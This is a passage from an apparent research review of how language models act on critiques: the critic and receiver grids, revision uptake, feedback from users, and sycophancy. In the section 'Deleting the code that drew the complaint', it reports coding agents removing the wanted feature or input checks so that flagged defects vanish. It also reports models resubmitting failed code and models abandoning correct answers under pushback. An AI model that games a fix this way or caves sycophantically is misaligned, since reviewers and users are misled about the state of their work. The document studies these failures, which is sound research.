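The overall mean is 27. The total variation is the sum of the squared distances from that mean, which is 17² + 13² + 13² + 17² = 916. Now replace each gain by its row's average, 12 for receiver A and 42 for receiver B. These values vary by 4 × 15² = 900, so the identity of the receiver accounts for 900/916, or 98%, of the variation. Replacing each gain by its column's average gives 4 × 2² = 16, so the critic accounts for the other 2%. In general,

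receiver's share = Σ (row average − overall mean)² / Σ (gain − overall mean)²

where both sums run over every cell, and the critic's share uses the column averages instead. In a real grid the two shares don't add up to 100%. The remainder consists of effects specific to a pair, such as a critic that suits one receiver unusually well, plus random noise.

Cupiał and colleagues report in the body of their paper that the receiver accounts for 77.1% to 96.5% of the variation in gain and the critic for 1.3% to 12.4%. Their appendix has slightly different figures, shown here with the average difference in acc@10 between a receiver's best and worst critics.

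| Task | Receiver | Critic | Remainder | Best critic minus worst, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 85.8% | 9.3% | 4.9% | 15.8 |
| Codeforces | 82.7% | 9.7% | 7.6% | 16.3 |
| BBEH Linguini | 79.9% | 13.2% | 6.9% | 11.7 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 96.3% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 9.0 |

They infer that a receiver's ability to act on feedback is a central bottleneck. The shares show that gains in this grid depend mostly on the receiver, but it is much less clear whether the gains depend on its ability to *use feedback*.

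### What the receiver's share includes

The shares depend on which models are in the grid. In the made-up example, gains are always 4 points higher with critic Y than with critic X. If receiver B's gains were 12 and 16 instead of 40 and 44, that difference would stay the same, but the critic's share would rise from 2% to 80% because the receivers would be nearly alike.

The study's receivers differ widely in ability. On ARC, Llama 3.2 1B gained 0.8 points with its best critic and Qwen3.5-27B gained 63.3, so nobody would seriously consider both for hard puzzles. The same thirteen models also serve as critics, so the critics vary just as widely. But the receiver's general ability affects the score more directly than the critic's, because the receiver has to solve the problem and the critic can only help.

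A bigger problem is that the analysis uses the raw gain without subtracting the gain from retrying alone. On Omni-MATH, the gain from retrying ranges from 7.4 points for Llama 3.2 1B to 49.6 for Qwen3.5-27B. Across the thirteen receivers, it correlates at about 0.75 with the gain under the best critic, as calculated from the published scores. So a good part of the receiver's share probably reflects how well models retry.

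Subtracting the retry gain changes which receivers look good at using feedback. On Omni-MATH, Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.6 points more with its best critic than by retrying, Qwen3.5-9B gained 33.8 more, and GPT-OSS-120B gained only 0.7 more. GPT-OSS-120B's small gain may not reflect poor use of feedback, because few of the critics had much knowledge that it lacked. Repeating the variance analysis on these differences would better test the bottleneck claim and would need no new runs.

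Each receiver also gets critiques of its own errors. Weak and strong models fail on different problems and make different mistakes, some of which are harder for a critic to diagnose. The analysis attributes this difference in difficulty to the receiver too.

Some receivers did much better with a different critic. On Codeforces, Llama 3.1 8B solved 12.5% of the problems with its own feedback and 45.9% with feedback from Qwen3.5-4B. Llama's own feedback was clearly limiting the system, unless Qwen3.5-4B's feedback more or less spelled out the program. An average over thirteen receivers can easily hide a case like this.

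### First attempts, gains and skill as a critic

Cupiał and colleagues argue that solving a problem on the first attempt and improving with feedback are different capabilities. On Codeforces, GPT-OSS-120B started at 68.3% and reached 81.2%, averaged over all critics. Gemma 4 31B started lower, at 57.5%, but reached 91.1%. Their normalised gains, meaning the gains as a share of the largest gain possible, are 41% and 79%.

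First-try accuracy and gain clearly diverge here, but they diverge almost as much without feedback. With plain retries, the same two models have normalised gains of 30% and 63%. Gemma 4 31B is better at recovering from a failed first attempt, with or without a critic's feedback.

Some first attempts may also have failed because the model reasoned at length and reached the limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt, or because it didn't put its answer in the required form. Gemma 4 26B solved only 24% of the Omni-MATH problems at its first attempt, against 46% for the much smaller Gemma 4 E4B, but after ten attempts with self-feedback it led by 67% to 53%. Cupiał and colleagues warn that a very large jump at the second attempt can be a formatting artefact. Such gains also increase the receiver's share of the variation, because they recur with every critic.

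Better solvers tended to be better critics, but not always. For each receiver, Cupiał and colleagues ranked the critics by their own first-try accuracy and compared that ranking with the receiver's average accuracy over the ten attempts with each critic. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that better solvers were always better critics, and 0 would mean no relation. The average correlation was 0.53 on Codeforces, 0.44 on Linguini, 0.33 on ARC and 0.21 on Omni-MATH. In 30% to 41% of comparisons between two critics, the weaker solver was the better critic.

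This agrees with the results from *MINT*, but first-try accuracy is a noisy measure of a critic's ability on the task. Gemma 4 26B was the best critic for ten of the thirteen receivers on Omni-MATH, despite its poor first attempts. If those attempts failed because of the token limit or the answer format, the model is better at mathematics than its rank suggests, and the true relation between solving and criticising is stronger than 0.21.

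*Socratic Students* (2025) paired one student, Qwen-7B, with teachers ranging from another Qwen-7B to Qwen-72B. For each larger teacher, the researchers selected questions it could answer. On mathematics, the student improved by nearly the same amount with every teacher, including the copy of itself. A teacher's extra ability may therefore be of little use once it knows the answer, but the student's gain from merely continuing the conversation could produce the same pattern.

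### When the critic can see the answer

Every critic in the main grid had to work without the answer. If they all gave poor feedback, they would differ little from one another and the critic would account for little of the variance, even if good feedback would have helped a great deal. So the variance analysis can't rule out feedback quality as the limit on performance.

Cupiał and colleagues tested this with the four Gemma 4 models, again pairing every receiver with every critic, but with up to five earlier exchanges visible. On Linguini, showing the critic the answer raised acc@10 from 0.195 to 0.463. The receivers were the same, so the quality of the feedback had been limiting their accuracy. The gain on ARC was much smaller, from 0.362 to 0.408.

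For the other two tasks, the score is the average of acc@1 to acc@10. On Omni-MATH, it rose from 0.428 to 0.475 when the critic saw the answer, and a full worked solution did no better (0.471). On Codeforces, where the critic already had the test results, adding a reference solution raised it only from 0.547 to 0.556. Knowing the answer seems to help most when the critic couldn't have worked it out.

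Increasing the visible history from one exchange to five also raised the same average by 0.094 on Omni-MATH and 0.123 on Codeforces. On Codeforces, the increase was about 0.21 when the critic was a better solver than the receiver and about 0.05 otherwise. The main grid's short history therefore probably limited how much the stronger critics could help, though the receivers also saw the longer history.

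Leakage could also explain the jump on Linguini. *SocraticPO* (2026), a study of training with a teacher model, warns that a teacher that has the answer may leak hints specific to the solution even when told not to. Such a teacher may also work backwards from the answer instead of diagnosing the student's error.

In the audit mentioned earlier, Cupiał and colleagues found leaks in at most 5% of the critics' messages. But a receiver can get nine messages on one problem. If each had an independent 5% chance of leaking, 37% of the problems that used all ten attempts would involve at least one leak. Many critics leaked less often, and leaks are unlikely to be independent, so 37% is closer to a worst case than an estimate. Even so, leakage could explain part of the 27-point rise.

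The audit did not cover Codeforces, where a critic could simply describe the whole program to a weak receiver like Llama 3.1 8B.

### Does a critique have a quality of its own?

All of this assumes that we can judge a critique's quality separately from its receiver. One might object that we can't, because a hint that helps one model may confuse another, so a critique is only good or bad for a particular model. Xu and colleagues' definition of information fits this objection, since it depends on the agent reading the feedback.

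Kim and colleagues tested this on 1,000 writing tasks. They first replaced a smaller critic with a larger one, keeping the draft and receiver fixed, and then replaced the receiver, keeping the draft and critique fixed. GPT-OSS-120B judged the quality of each critique without seeing the revision, and separately judged how faithfully the revision followed the critique. The changes below are on a ten-point scale.

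| Change | Critique quality | Adherence to the critique | Gain in the quality of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic, same receiver | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger receiver, same critique | none | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

In one case, the higher-scoring of two critiques was less useful. Both critiques were of the same martial-arts story. The 8B critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a bigger role, and the receiver, Qwen3-8B, largely did so. The 32B critic suggested a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. Its critique scored higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the receiver adopted only isolated pieces of it, and adherence was lower (3.50 against 8.75). Kim and colleagues chose this case because it shows the effect, so it isn't evidence of how common the effect is.

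The averages support the objection less strongly than they seem to. The larger critics' critiques were only slightly better by the judge's own scores, so one would expect only a small gain. A larger receiver would also write a better story without a critique, and these comparisons have no control for that. The difference in adherence is more convincing because it concerns the critique specifically, but it shows that larger models carry out instructions better, which is a difference in utilisation. To show that quality itself is relative to the receiver, one would need to find a critic that is better than another for some receivers and worse for others.

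Training experiments provide some evidence that a critic helps more when it is tailored to the receiver. Kim and colleagues trained three copies of a critic, each to help a different receiver, and used each copy's critiques to produce training examples for Qwen3-8B. The critic tailored to Qwen3-8B improved its score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the critic tailored to Qwen3-4B and 2.29 for the one tailored to Llama 3.2 3B. Even the critic trained for Llama, a small model from another family, produced 63% of the matched critic's gain. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) reports a similar effect for worked answers used in training. Across 30 teachers and six students, correct answers from the strongest teacher were not always the best for a given student.

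In the grid of Cupiał and colleagues, good critics were mostly good for every receiver. Besides its ten wins on Omni-MATH, Gemma 4 26B was the best critic for eight of thirteen receivers on Codeforces. If a critic's quality depended entirely on the receiver, one model would be unlikely to win so often. The exceptions on Codeforces included all three Llama models and the smallest Qwen model, so weaker receivers may need a different kind of help.

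Part of a critique's quality doesn't depend on the receiver. A critique that calls a correct line of code wrong is false whoever reads it. But how much a true critique helps depends on what the receiver already knows and can do. It therefore makes sense to grade a critique's correctness by itself and to report its usefulness for a stated set of receivers.

How much the pairing matters is still uncertain. Effects specific to a pair account for at most the remainder in the variance analysis, which is 2.5% to 7.6% of the total and much smaller than the receiver's share. When choosing a critic for a receiver that is already fixed, only the critic's share and the remainder matter. The remainder makes up about a third of those two combined on Omni-MATH and Linguini, 44% on Codeforces and two-thirds on ARC. Some of it is noise, but we can't tell how much from a grid with one run per pair. Running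 every pair again would separate the noise from the pair effects, but each pass takes about 290,000 problem-solving episodes.

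## Checking whether a revision does what the feedback asked

The grid experiments show how much receivers gain with different critics, but not what a receiver did with any particular critique. A revision can follow the critique in full and still fail because the critique was incomplete or the rewrite broke something else, and a revision that ignores the critique can pass because another attempt happened to work. Telling these cases apart requires checking the revision against each request in the critique.

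### Five attempts with and without feedback

In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues first compare two final scores and then examine the revisions. Both scores count a task as solved if any of K attempts passes.

- For *Pass@K*, the model makes K independent attempts and sees only the task each time.
- For *Seq@K*, it makes them in order. After each failure, it sees its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

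Subtracting the first attempt leaves the two gains:

gain from resampling = Pass@K − Pass@1

gain from feedback = Seq@K − Seq@1

The experiments cover 16 models and seven benchmarks, though no benchmark includes every model. Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, Pass@5 and Seq@5 have a rank correlation of 0.68. Much of that correlation arises because both measures include the first attempt, which is about equally likely to succeed in either setting. The gain from extra samples and the gain from feedback have a correlation of −0.08, so a model that gains a lot from extra samples is no more likely than another to gain a lot from feedback.

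The 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.47 to +0.31, which excludes a strong positive relationship but not a modest one. Two features of the data would also hide any relationship. In 11 of the 26 combinations, resampling added nothing, so those 11 can't be ranked against each other. On AdvancedIF, a test of following many instructions at once, every model finished above 93%, so a model's gain there mostly reflects its starting score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 60 points and Qwen3.6 Max gained 33, but both solved every task by the end.

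Feedback also changes the gap between the best and worst models. On AdvancedIF, the gap is 33.3 points under Pass@5 and 6.7 under Seq@5. The feedback lists the instructions the model broke, much like guided refinement in RefineBench, and nearly all the models could then follow them. On HumanEval Pro, where a model writes a function and then a harder one that builds on it, the gap grows from 10.8 points to 51.7. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval Pro tasks solved.

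| Model | Pass@5 | Seq@5, told only that the code failed | Seq@5, shown failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

The feedback in the last column comes from a test program, so all four models have the same critic. It shows up to two failed tests, with the expected and actual output of each. Gemini ranks last without feedback and second with it. Only Sonnet improves much when told just that its code failed, presumably because it can often work out why. Gemini mostly needs the failed tests to improve, but then uses them about as well as Sonnet. Qwen improves little even with the tests.

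These differences matter when choosing a model for a system that revises its work. Yen and colleagues simulated a developer who tries the four models on ten tasks and keeps the best one. On HumanEval Pro, the model picked by three attempts with feedback later had a solve rate 26 points higher than the one picked by Pass@5, and the trial cost 21% less. On MBPP Pro, a similar set of programming tasks, the advantage was 8 points.

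The task sets are small. AdvancedIF has 30 tasks in this comparison, so a gap of 6.7 points is two tasks. HumanEval Pro has 40 tasks, each run three times, and the 95% interval for the increase in the gap runs from 12.5 to 52.5 points, so we can be fairly confident that the gap grew, but not by how much. On MBPP Pro the gap grew from 18.5 to 31.1 points, but the interval for that increase includes zero.

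### What the revisions did

Yen and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 examine revisions on 102 tasks. It read the task, the grading criteria, the earlier attempts, the feedback and the revision, without seeing which model had written the revision or whether the revision had passed. It listed each change requested in the feedback, judged whether the request was valid, and recorded whether the revision satisfied it fully, partly or not at all, with a quotation as evidence.

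This procedure measures the critic and the receiver separately. Leaving aside four defective tasks, 131 of 973 revisions (13%) followed feedback that contained no valid request, for example because a test contradicted the task. A final score would blame the receiver for any failure among them. Of the remaining 842 revisions,

- 186 (22%) satisfied none of the requests,
- 289 (34%) satisfied some,
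- 367 (44%) satisfied all.

The middle group is broad, since partly satisfying one request out of several is enough to qualify.

Revisions that satisfied none of the requests almost never passed. This was nearly inevitable in these runs, because the feedback came from failed tests or from a critic that could see the grading criteria, and a revision had to fix the faults they identified to pass. With a weaker critic, more revisions would presumably pass despite ignoring the feedback. More surprisingly, many revisions that satisfied every request also failed.

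No person checked the labels. Claude Sonnet independently annotated 165 of the revisions and chose the same category as the first annotator 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) was 0.73 overall but only 0.53 on DKR, a benchmark of specialist tasks that *Seq@K* takes from the larger CLBench collection. Both annotators are Claude models, as are three of the receivers, so the annotators may make the same mistakes, which their agreement wouldn't reveal. The percentages are probably good enough to show that partial uptake is common, but a difference of a few points between models would mean little.

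### Resubmitting the same answer

One kind of failure, resubmitting the same answer, can be detected without an annotator. On the two programming benchmarks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were exact copies of the attempt that had just failed, compared with 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same code.

In one example, the task was to write a function that detects a negative running balance in a bank account, and a second function that does this for several accounts. Because of a mistake in the benchmark, the prompt named both functions `below_zero`, but the tests called the second one `any_account_below_zero`. The feedback showed the failed call, including the correct name.

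Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function, left the logic unchanged and passed on the second attempt. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted its first answer twice. On its fourth attempt, it wrote that the mismatch was due to a copying error in the task, and kept the old name. Its fifth attempt was identical to its first.

Qwen was able to rename a function, and its explanation shows that it had detected the discrepancy. This example is therefore much clearer evidence of resistance than most of the mathematical examples in the Feedback Friction study. It comes from one of the 15 defective tasks that Yen and colleagues removed from their score comparisons, but that doesn't weaken it as a test of uptake, because only the feedback gave the name.

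### Fixing one fault and causing another

Revisions that satisfy every request can still fail if they break something that worked before. This was a particular problem on AdvancedIF and DKR, where an answer must meet all of its requirements to pass.

A DKR task shows how this can go on for several rounds. GPT-5.2 had to review material for a podcast under 18 requirements. Four of them caused trouble:

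- Requirement 4: point out damaging generalisations about groups of people.
- Requirement 8: point out discriminatory interview questions.
- Requirement 11: don't rewrite content that raises serious ethical concerns.
- Requirement 16: label each item "No Issue", "Needs Revision" or "High Risk".

GPT-5.2 also critiqued its own first attempt and had access to the grading criteria when it did. It checked for inconsistent labels and for language that disparaged a whole category of people.

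| Attempt | Requirements failed | Newly fixed | Newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 8, 11, 16 | | |
| 2 | 8, 11, 16 | 4 | |
| 3 | 4, 16 | 8, 11 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | |
| 5 | 11 | 4 | 11 |

The fifth attempt dealt with the last complaint, but it also proposed new wording for material that the grader thought should go to someone more senior. GPT-5.2 met each of the 18 requirements in at least one attempt but never met all of them in the same attempt. Its final score is the same as that of a model that had ignored every critique.

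Some of these changes may come from the grader. Yen and colleagues note that it graded the labels more leniently in the later attempts, so requirement 16 may have passed without the answer improving. Inconsistent grading of borderline cases can also make a stable answer appear to get worse repeatedly.

Even a low rate of breakage matters when there are many requirements. With a critic that could see the criteria, about 2.1% of the DKR requirements that had passed on the first attempt failed in the model's best later attempt. If that rate applied independently to each of the 14 requirements GPT-5.2 met at first, the model would have a 26% chance of breaking at least one. The rate was almost the same, 2.2%, when models answered again without feedback, so most of the breakage may come from rewriting the whole answer rather than from the critique.

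### How much the critic has to know

The same analysis of individual requirements gives a cleaner measure of what a critique adds. For each DKR task, Yen and colleagues took the requirements that the first attempt failed and counted how many the best later attempt met. They pooled results across five models, with 30 tasks per model.

| What the model sees before trying again | Failed requirements repaired |
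|---|---|
| Only the task | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the fact that they failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that can't see the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that can see them | 73.8% |

The ordinary critique barely raised the repair rate above the retry baseline in the first row, while the critique based on the criteria doubled it. Every row used the same receivers, so the critic was the main limit on improvement here.

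With the better critiques, the five models repaired between 69.8% and 77.1% of their failed requirements. That 7.3-point range is small compared with the 37-point difference between the two kinds of critic. The model receiving the critique mattered far more in the student–teacher grid, but that grid included some very weak receivers, and the five here were all strong.

It would be too harsh to call the ordinary critiques bad. One DKR task casts the model as a strength coach for women, and a man asks it for a training plan. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly refused, because the man plays for a men's netball team. The criteria demanded that it give his gender explicitly as the reason. A sensible critic could easily approve that refusal, and only one that had read the criteria would know to object. Some of the 37 points therefore measure inside knowledge of how the grader marks. (DeepSeek failed the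 requirement on all five attempts even with a critic that had this knowledge.)

Final scores hide most of what a revision repaired. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 77.1% of its failed requirements and GPT-5.2 repaired 76.1%, both using directive critiques they wrote themselves after seeing the criteria. But Opus solved 50% of the 30 tasks and GPT-5.2 solved only 30%, a difference of six tasks. This makes Opus look much better at using feedback, even though the two models repaired about the same share of requirements. The difference in tasks solved must come from how the remaining failures were spread across the tasks.

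Replacing the full text of earlier attempts with a summary lowered success by 14.4 points on the medical benchmark HealthBench and by 6.1 on DKR, but hardly changed it on the programming tasks. A summary may omit details that a model needs to preserve what already worked.

### Revising with and without a user's complaint

The feedback in these experiments mostly comes from graders and tests, which are more systematic than ordinary users. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset in which only 3.89% of about a million ChatGPT conversations contain feedback, some of it no more specific than "wrong".

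*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether such feedback helps. A receiver revised each answer twice, once with the user's feedback and once with only a general instruction to improve the answer, which serves as the retry baseline. The large receiver was Gemini 3 Flash and the small one was Qwen3-8B.

They used two kinds of data. For the first, they took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions and had a model plant an error in each, in four different ways: reversing a cause and its effect, swapping one name for another, flipping a logical condition or deleting a vital detail. In one case, a database command to delete inactive users became a command to delete all users. The same model also wrote a short, casual complaint like one a user might type.

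The second kind of data is 1,000 complaints from real conversations. A filter kept only complaints that, if addressed, would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. It excluded, for example, a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether each revision had resolved the issue.

| Data | Receiver | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
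| Planted errors | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Small | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% |

The large model resolved 89% of the real issues when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't, so the feedback was responsible for only about 19 percentage points.

The wording of the feedback made a big difference to the small model. On a sample of planted errors, feedback that gave the correction raised its resolution rate by about 32 points, compared with 17 for feedback that only identified the problem and 10 for feedback that only said something was wrong. So for a weaker model, roughly half of the benefit of full feedback comes from being given the correction.

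### Why a judge often prefers the unrepaired answer

The same judge also compared the two revisions of each answer directly and picked the better one. For real conversations, it picked the large model's revision made without feedback in 55.4% of cases and the one made with feedback in 32.5%. For the small model, the figures were 51.8% and 35.0%.

Because this could be reasonable where both revisions had fixed the problem, Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had fixed it and the other had not. The judge still chose the fixed version in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. It did better on planted errors, at 54.6% and 80.8% respectively.

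The two measures disagree partly because the judge has different information for each. When it checks for resolution, it sees the complaint and looks for that one change. In the direct comparison, it sees the conversation and the two revisions but not the complaint, so it has to find the error itself. An error that Gemini 3 Flash could not find on its own is likely to be hard for a related judge to find too. In a test of this, Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions. It picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time for errors it had been able to fix without feedback, and 72.2% of the time for errors where it had needed feedback.

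The judge also seems to reward polish. Without a complaint to address, a receiver focuses more on tone, structure and formatting, whereas feedback leads it to change the content. The large model took revisions that still contained the error and revised them again, with or without the complaint. The judge preferred the version revised without the complaint by 57.3% to 28.9%. In the 123 cases where only the version revised with the complaint had fixed the error, the judge chose that version 34.2% of the time.

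The resolution score is also flawed on real conversations, because it measures whether a revision did what the user said, and only one of the two receivers was given the user's feedback. If the user was wrong, or had an unusual preference that the filter missed, the revision without feedback could be the better answer and still lose. Human annotators agreed well with the judge's resolution decisions on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81), but poorly on real conversations (0.24). The 89% and 70% therefore show little more than the likely direction of the effect. For the same reasons, the judge's choices in the other 66% of the large model's real cases may not all be mistakes.

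The planted errors give firmer evidence because the correct answer is known, but the crucial cases are a small group that labelling mistakes can easily distort. Both revisions were right in about 1,700 of the 2,000 cases. If the judge wrongly marks 3% of successful revisions as failures, some 50 of those cases would wrongly enter the group where only feedback worked. That group has 205 cases, so about a quarter of them would be false. In those, both revisions are right, so the judge's preference would not be an error. This probably explains some of the judge's poor performance, but hardly all of it.

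Checking whether a specific fault is gone is a safer way to measure uptake than judging which revision looks better. This check still has a weakness, because there is more than one way to make a fault disappear.

### Deleting the code that drew the complaint

A coding agent can satisfy a complaint about a new feature by deleting the feature. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, measured how often agents do this, using 25 pull requests to copies of ten open-source projects. Each pull request added a small feature that broke a project rule or had a similar defect. For example, a data-handling module might import code from the web interface even though the project forbids it.

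Three Claude models worked on each pull request five times, making 125 runs per condition. They either reviewed the change on their own or received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. The findings gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair, but no code. In one condition, the checker also flagged cases where the model had deleted a file that the pull request had added. The table counts a run as repaired only if the code compiled and the feature survived.

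| Model | Alone | With findings | With findings and deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% repaired, 13 deletions | 54%, 19 deletions | 69%, 7 deletions |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46%, 31 deletions | 70%, 29 deletions | 90%, 2 deletions |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45%, 44 deletions | 85%, 17 deletions | 93%, no deletions |

In the middle column, the planted defect was gone in all 125 of Fable's runs, which is perfect uptake if the feedback is read literally. But in 17 of those runs, Fable had removed the feature that someone wanted. Agents also removed features in subtler ways. In 21 Python repairs across the whole study, the agent kept the file but deleted the check on user input that the pull request was written to add.

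One pull request shows the opposite problem, in which the receiver does worse because it follows the feedback faithfully. The change had broken four calls to a function, but the checker reported only one. Haiku fixed only that call in four of its five runs, whereas it fixed all four every time when it worked alone. Wynter suggests that Haiku treated the checker's findings as a complete list. The failure began with the checker's incomplete report, but Sonnet and Fable avoided it by changing the function so that every call worked.

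There are reasons for some caution about the large gains from the checker. Wynter's company sells CodeAssure, and the tool could detect all 31 planted defects, which no checker would manage in ordinary use. Agents given findings could also have a second session, while those working alone had only one. Comparing the last two columns is fairer because they differ only in the deletion check. The benefit of that check was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Fable.

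Agents that received review comments from GitHub Copilot did about as well as those working alone. Sonnet repaired 46% of its runs either way, and 90% with the checker. Copilot did not have the project-specific rules and its agents had a single session, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two products. Still, the results suggest that the agents could make most of these repairs once someone told them what was wrong.

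### Agents under review on GitHub

Public GitHub records could show how agents respond to human reviewers, but most contain no human critique. Of 33,596 pull requests by agents in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 84% had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 accepted pull requests, of which 79.1% showed no sign of feedback and revision. In 7.7%, the agent's work went through a feedback loop. In another 7.7%, the reviewers changed the code themselves, so acceptance does not show whether the agent used feedback.

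*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* examines 6,519 conversations in which people reviewed code written by agents. Only 17.5% led to a related change without further exchanges, compared with 47.6% when people reviewed other people's code. Conversations about agents' code were also 11.8% longer. In one, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes to a separate pull request. The agent promised to create one, then said it could not, and the reviewer complained that it should have said so first.

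Many of the conversations outside the 17.5% continued, and some later ended in a change, so the figure is not a rate of uptake. The study also counts a change only if the project accepted the whole pull request. An agent that did everything the reviewer asked would count as having changed nothing if the project then rejected the pull request for another reason. People may also give agents different kinds of work and comment on it differently.

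Feedback quality is just as hard to measure from these records. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers 7,416 comments by automated reviewers and finds no meaningful link between the quality of the comments and whether projects accepted the code. It defines quality as relevance, clarity and conciseness, which a false comment can also have. Acceptance is also a poor measure of uptake, for the reasons above.

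*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) avoids some of these problems by turning human reviewers' comments into executable tests. It has 234 comments from 184 pull requests. An automated reviewer comments on the original code, a fixed coding agent revises the code, and the tests show whether the revision resolves the issues the humans raised. Because the coding agent is fixed, the scores compare the automated reviewers. A validation step with the same agent had cut the number of comments from 481 to 234, presumably by removing those the agent could not satisfy even when given the human's comment. If so, the benchmark largely excludes failures caused by the agent's inability to make the fix, but it covers only problems that this one agent can solve. It also gives an automated reviewer no credit for finding a genuine fault that the humans missed.

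## Wrong feedback and the ability to reject it

The measures so far mostly credit a receiver for doing what a critique asked. But a receiver that makes every requested change will also make the wrong ones, and some of those will spoil a correct answer. Compliance is therefore a poor measure of utilisation. A good receiver shows *selective uptake*, which means acting on correct feedback and rejecting wrong feedback.

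Wrong critiques are common enough that models need to be able to reject them. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that model reviewers tend to over-criticise correct code, and that asking them to explain their verdicts or propose fixes can make this worse. In JETTS, complaints about style sometimes led receivers to abandon correct answers. *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025) points out that a judge may also invent facts, be biased or mislead on purpose.

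### Repair and loss

Measuring selective uptake requires two rates. The *repair rate* is the share of wrong answers that the receiver corrects after a correct critique. The *loss rate* is the share of right answers that it changes to wrong ones after a wrong critique.

In an invented example, 70 of a receiver's 100 first answers are right. A critic correctly faults 24 of the 30 wrong answers and wrongly faults 21 of the 70 right ones. The answers it doesn't fault stay unchanged. The table compares two receivers that start from these answers.

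| | Cautious receiver | Compliant receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Repair rate | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Loss rate | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 14.4 | 18.0 |
| Right answers lost | 8.4 | 14.7 |
| Net gain | 6.0 | 3.3 |

The compliant receiver makes better use of correct critiques, yet it gains only about half as much overall.

To see when criticism pays, let a be the first accuracy, s the share of wrong answers that the critic correctly faults, and f the share of right answers that it wrongly faults. With repair rate R and loss rate L,

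Gain = (1 − a)·s·R − a·f·L

The gain is positive when a is below sR / (sR + fL). With this critic (s = 0.8, f = 0.3), the cautious receiver benefits if fewer than 80% of its first answers are right, and the compliant one only if fewer than 74% are. Yang and colleagues' equation would give the same gains, but its CS and CL combine the critic's error rates with the receiver's response to the critiques.

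A critic's complaints also become less reliable as the receiver improves. Here, 21 of the 45 complaints (47%) are wrong. If 90 of the first answers were right, the same critic would correctly fault 8 wrong answers and wrongly fault 27 right ones, so 77% of its complaints would be wrong.

### What feedback experiments and sycophancy tests miss

Jiang and colleagues and Cupiał and colleagues both give feedback only after errors, so their experiments can measure repairs of wrong answers but not losses of right ones. By that measure, the cautious receiver would score 14.4 repairs and the compliant one 18, which ranks them in the wrong order. One test in *Critique-GRPO* (2025) is even narrower, using critiques only on questions that the model failed in all four attempts. An engineer who used results like these to choose or train a receiver would be rewarding compliance.

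Research on *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user, often has the opposite gap. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) challenges a model's answers and counts only changes from right to wrong, because a change from wrong to right is not clearly an error. This is a sensible way to define sycophancy, but a model that never changed an answer would get a perfect score.

SycEval, a 2025 benchmark of mathematical and medical questions, records changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Its rebuttals escalate from plain contradiction to a claim of expertise, then an argument, then a fabricated citation. It combines both kinds of change into one overall sycophancy rate. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this gives the same label to caving in without new evidence and to correcting an error after a valid challenge. According to *PARROT* (2025), the overall rate was near 58% and most of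 the changes were from wrong to right, so most of what SycEval counted as sycophancy improved the answer.

### Early tests with challenges that give no reason

For the FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten models seven classification tasks and challenged every answer, right or wrong. They used five challenges, none of which offered a reason. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average.

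Every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but the difference was usually small. On average, the ten models changed 53% of their wrong answers and 41% of their right ones. Some changes to wrong answers replaced one error with another. Because most first answers were right, the models lost more correct answers than they gained, even though they changed right answers slightly less often. GPT-4 was among the more selective models, changing 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points.

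The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. It was 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 22.9 after "I don't think so, are you sure?" Models changed 47.0% of their answers when the challenger claimed a doctorate in linguistics, compared with 57.3% when the challenger made the same objection without that claim. These figures don't clearly support Laban and colleagues' conclusion that claiming authority is an effective way to make a model change its answer.

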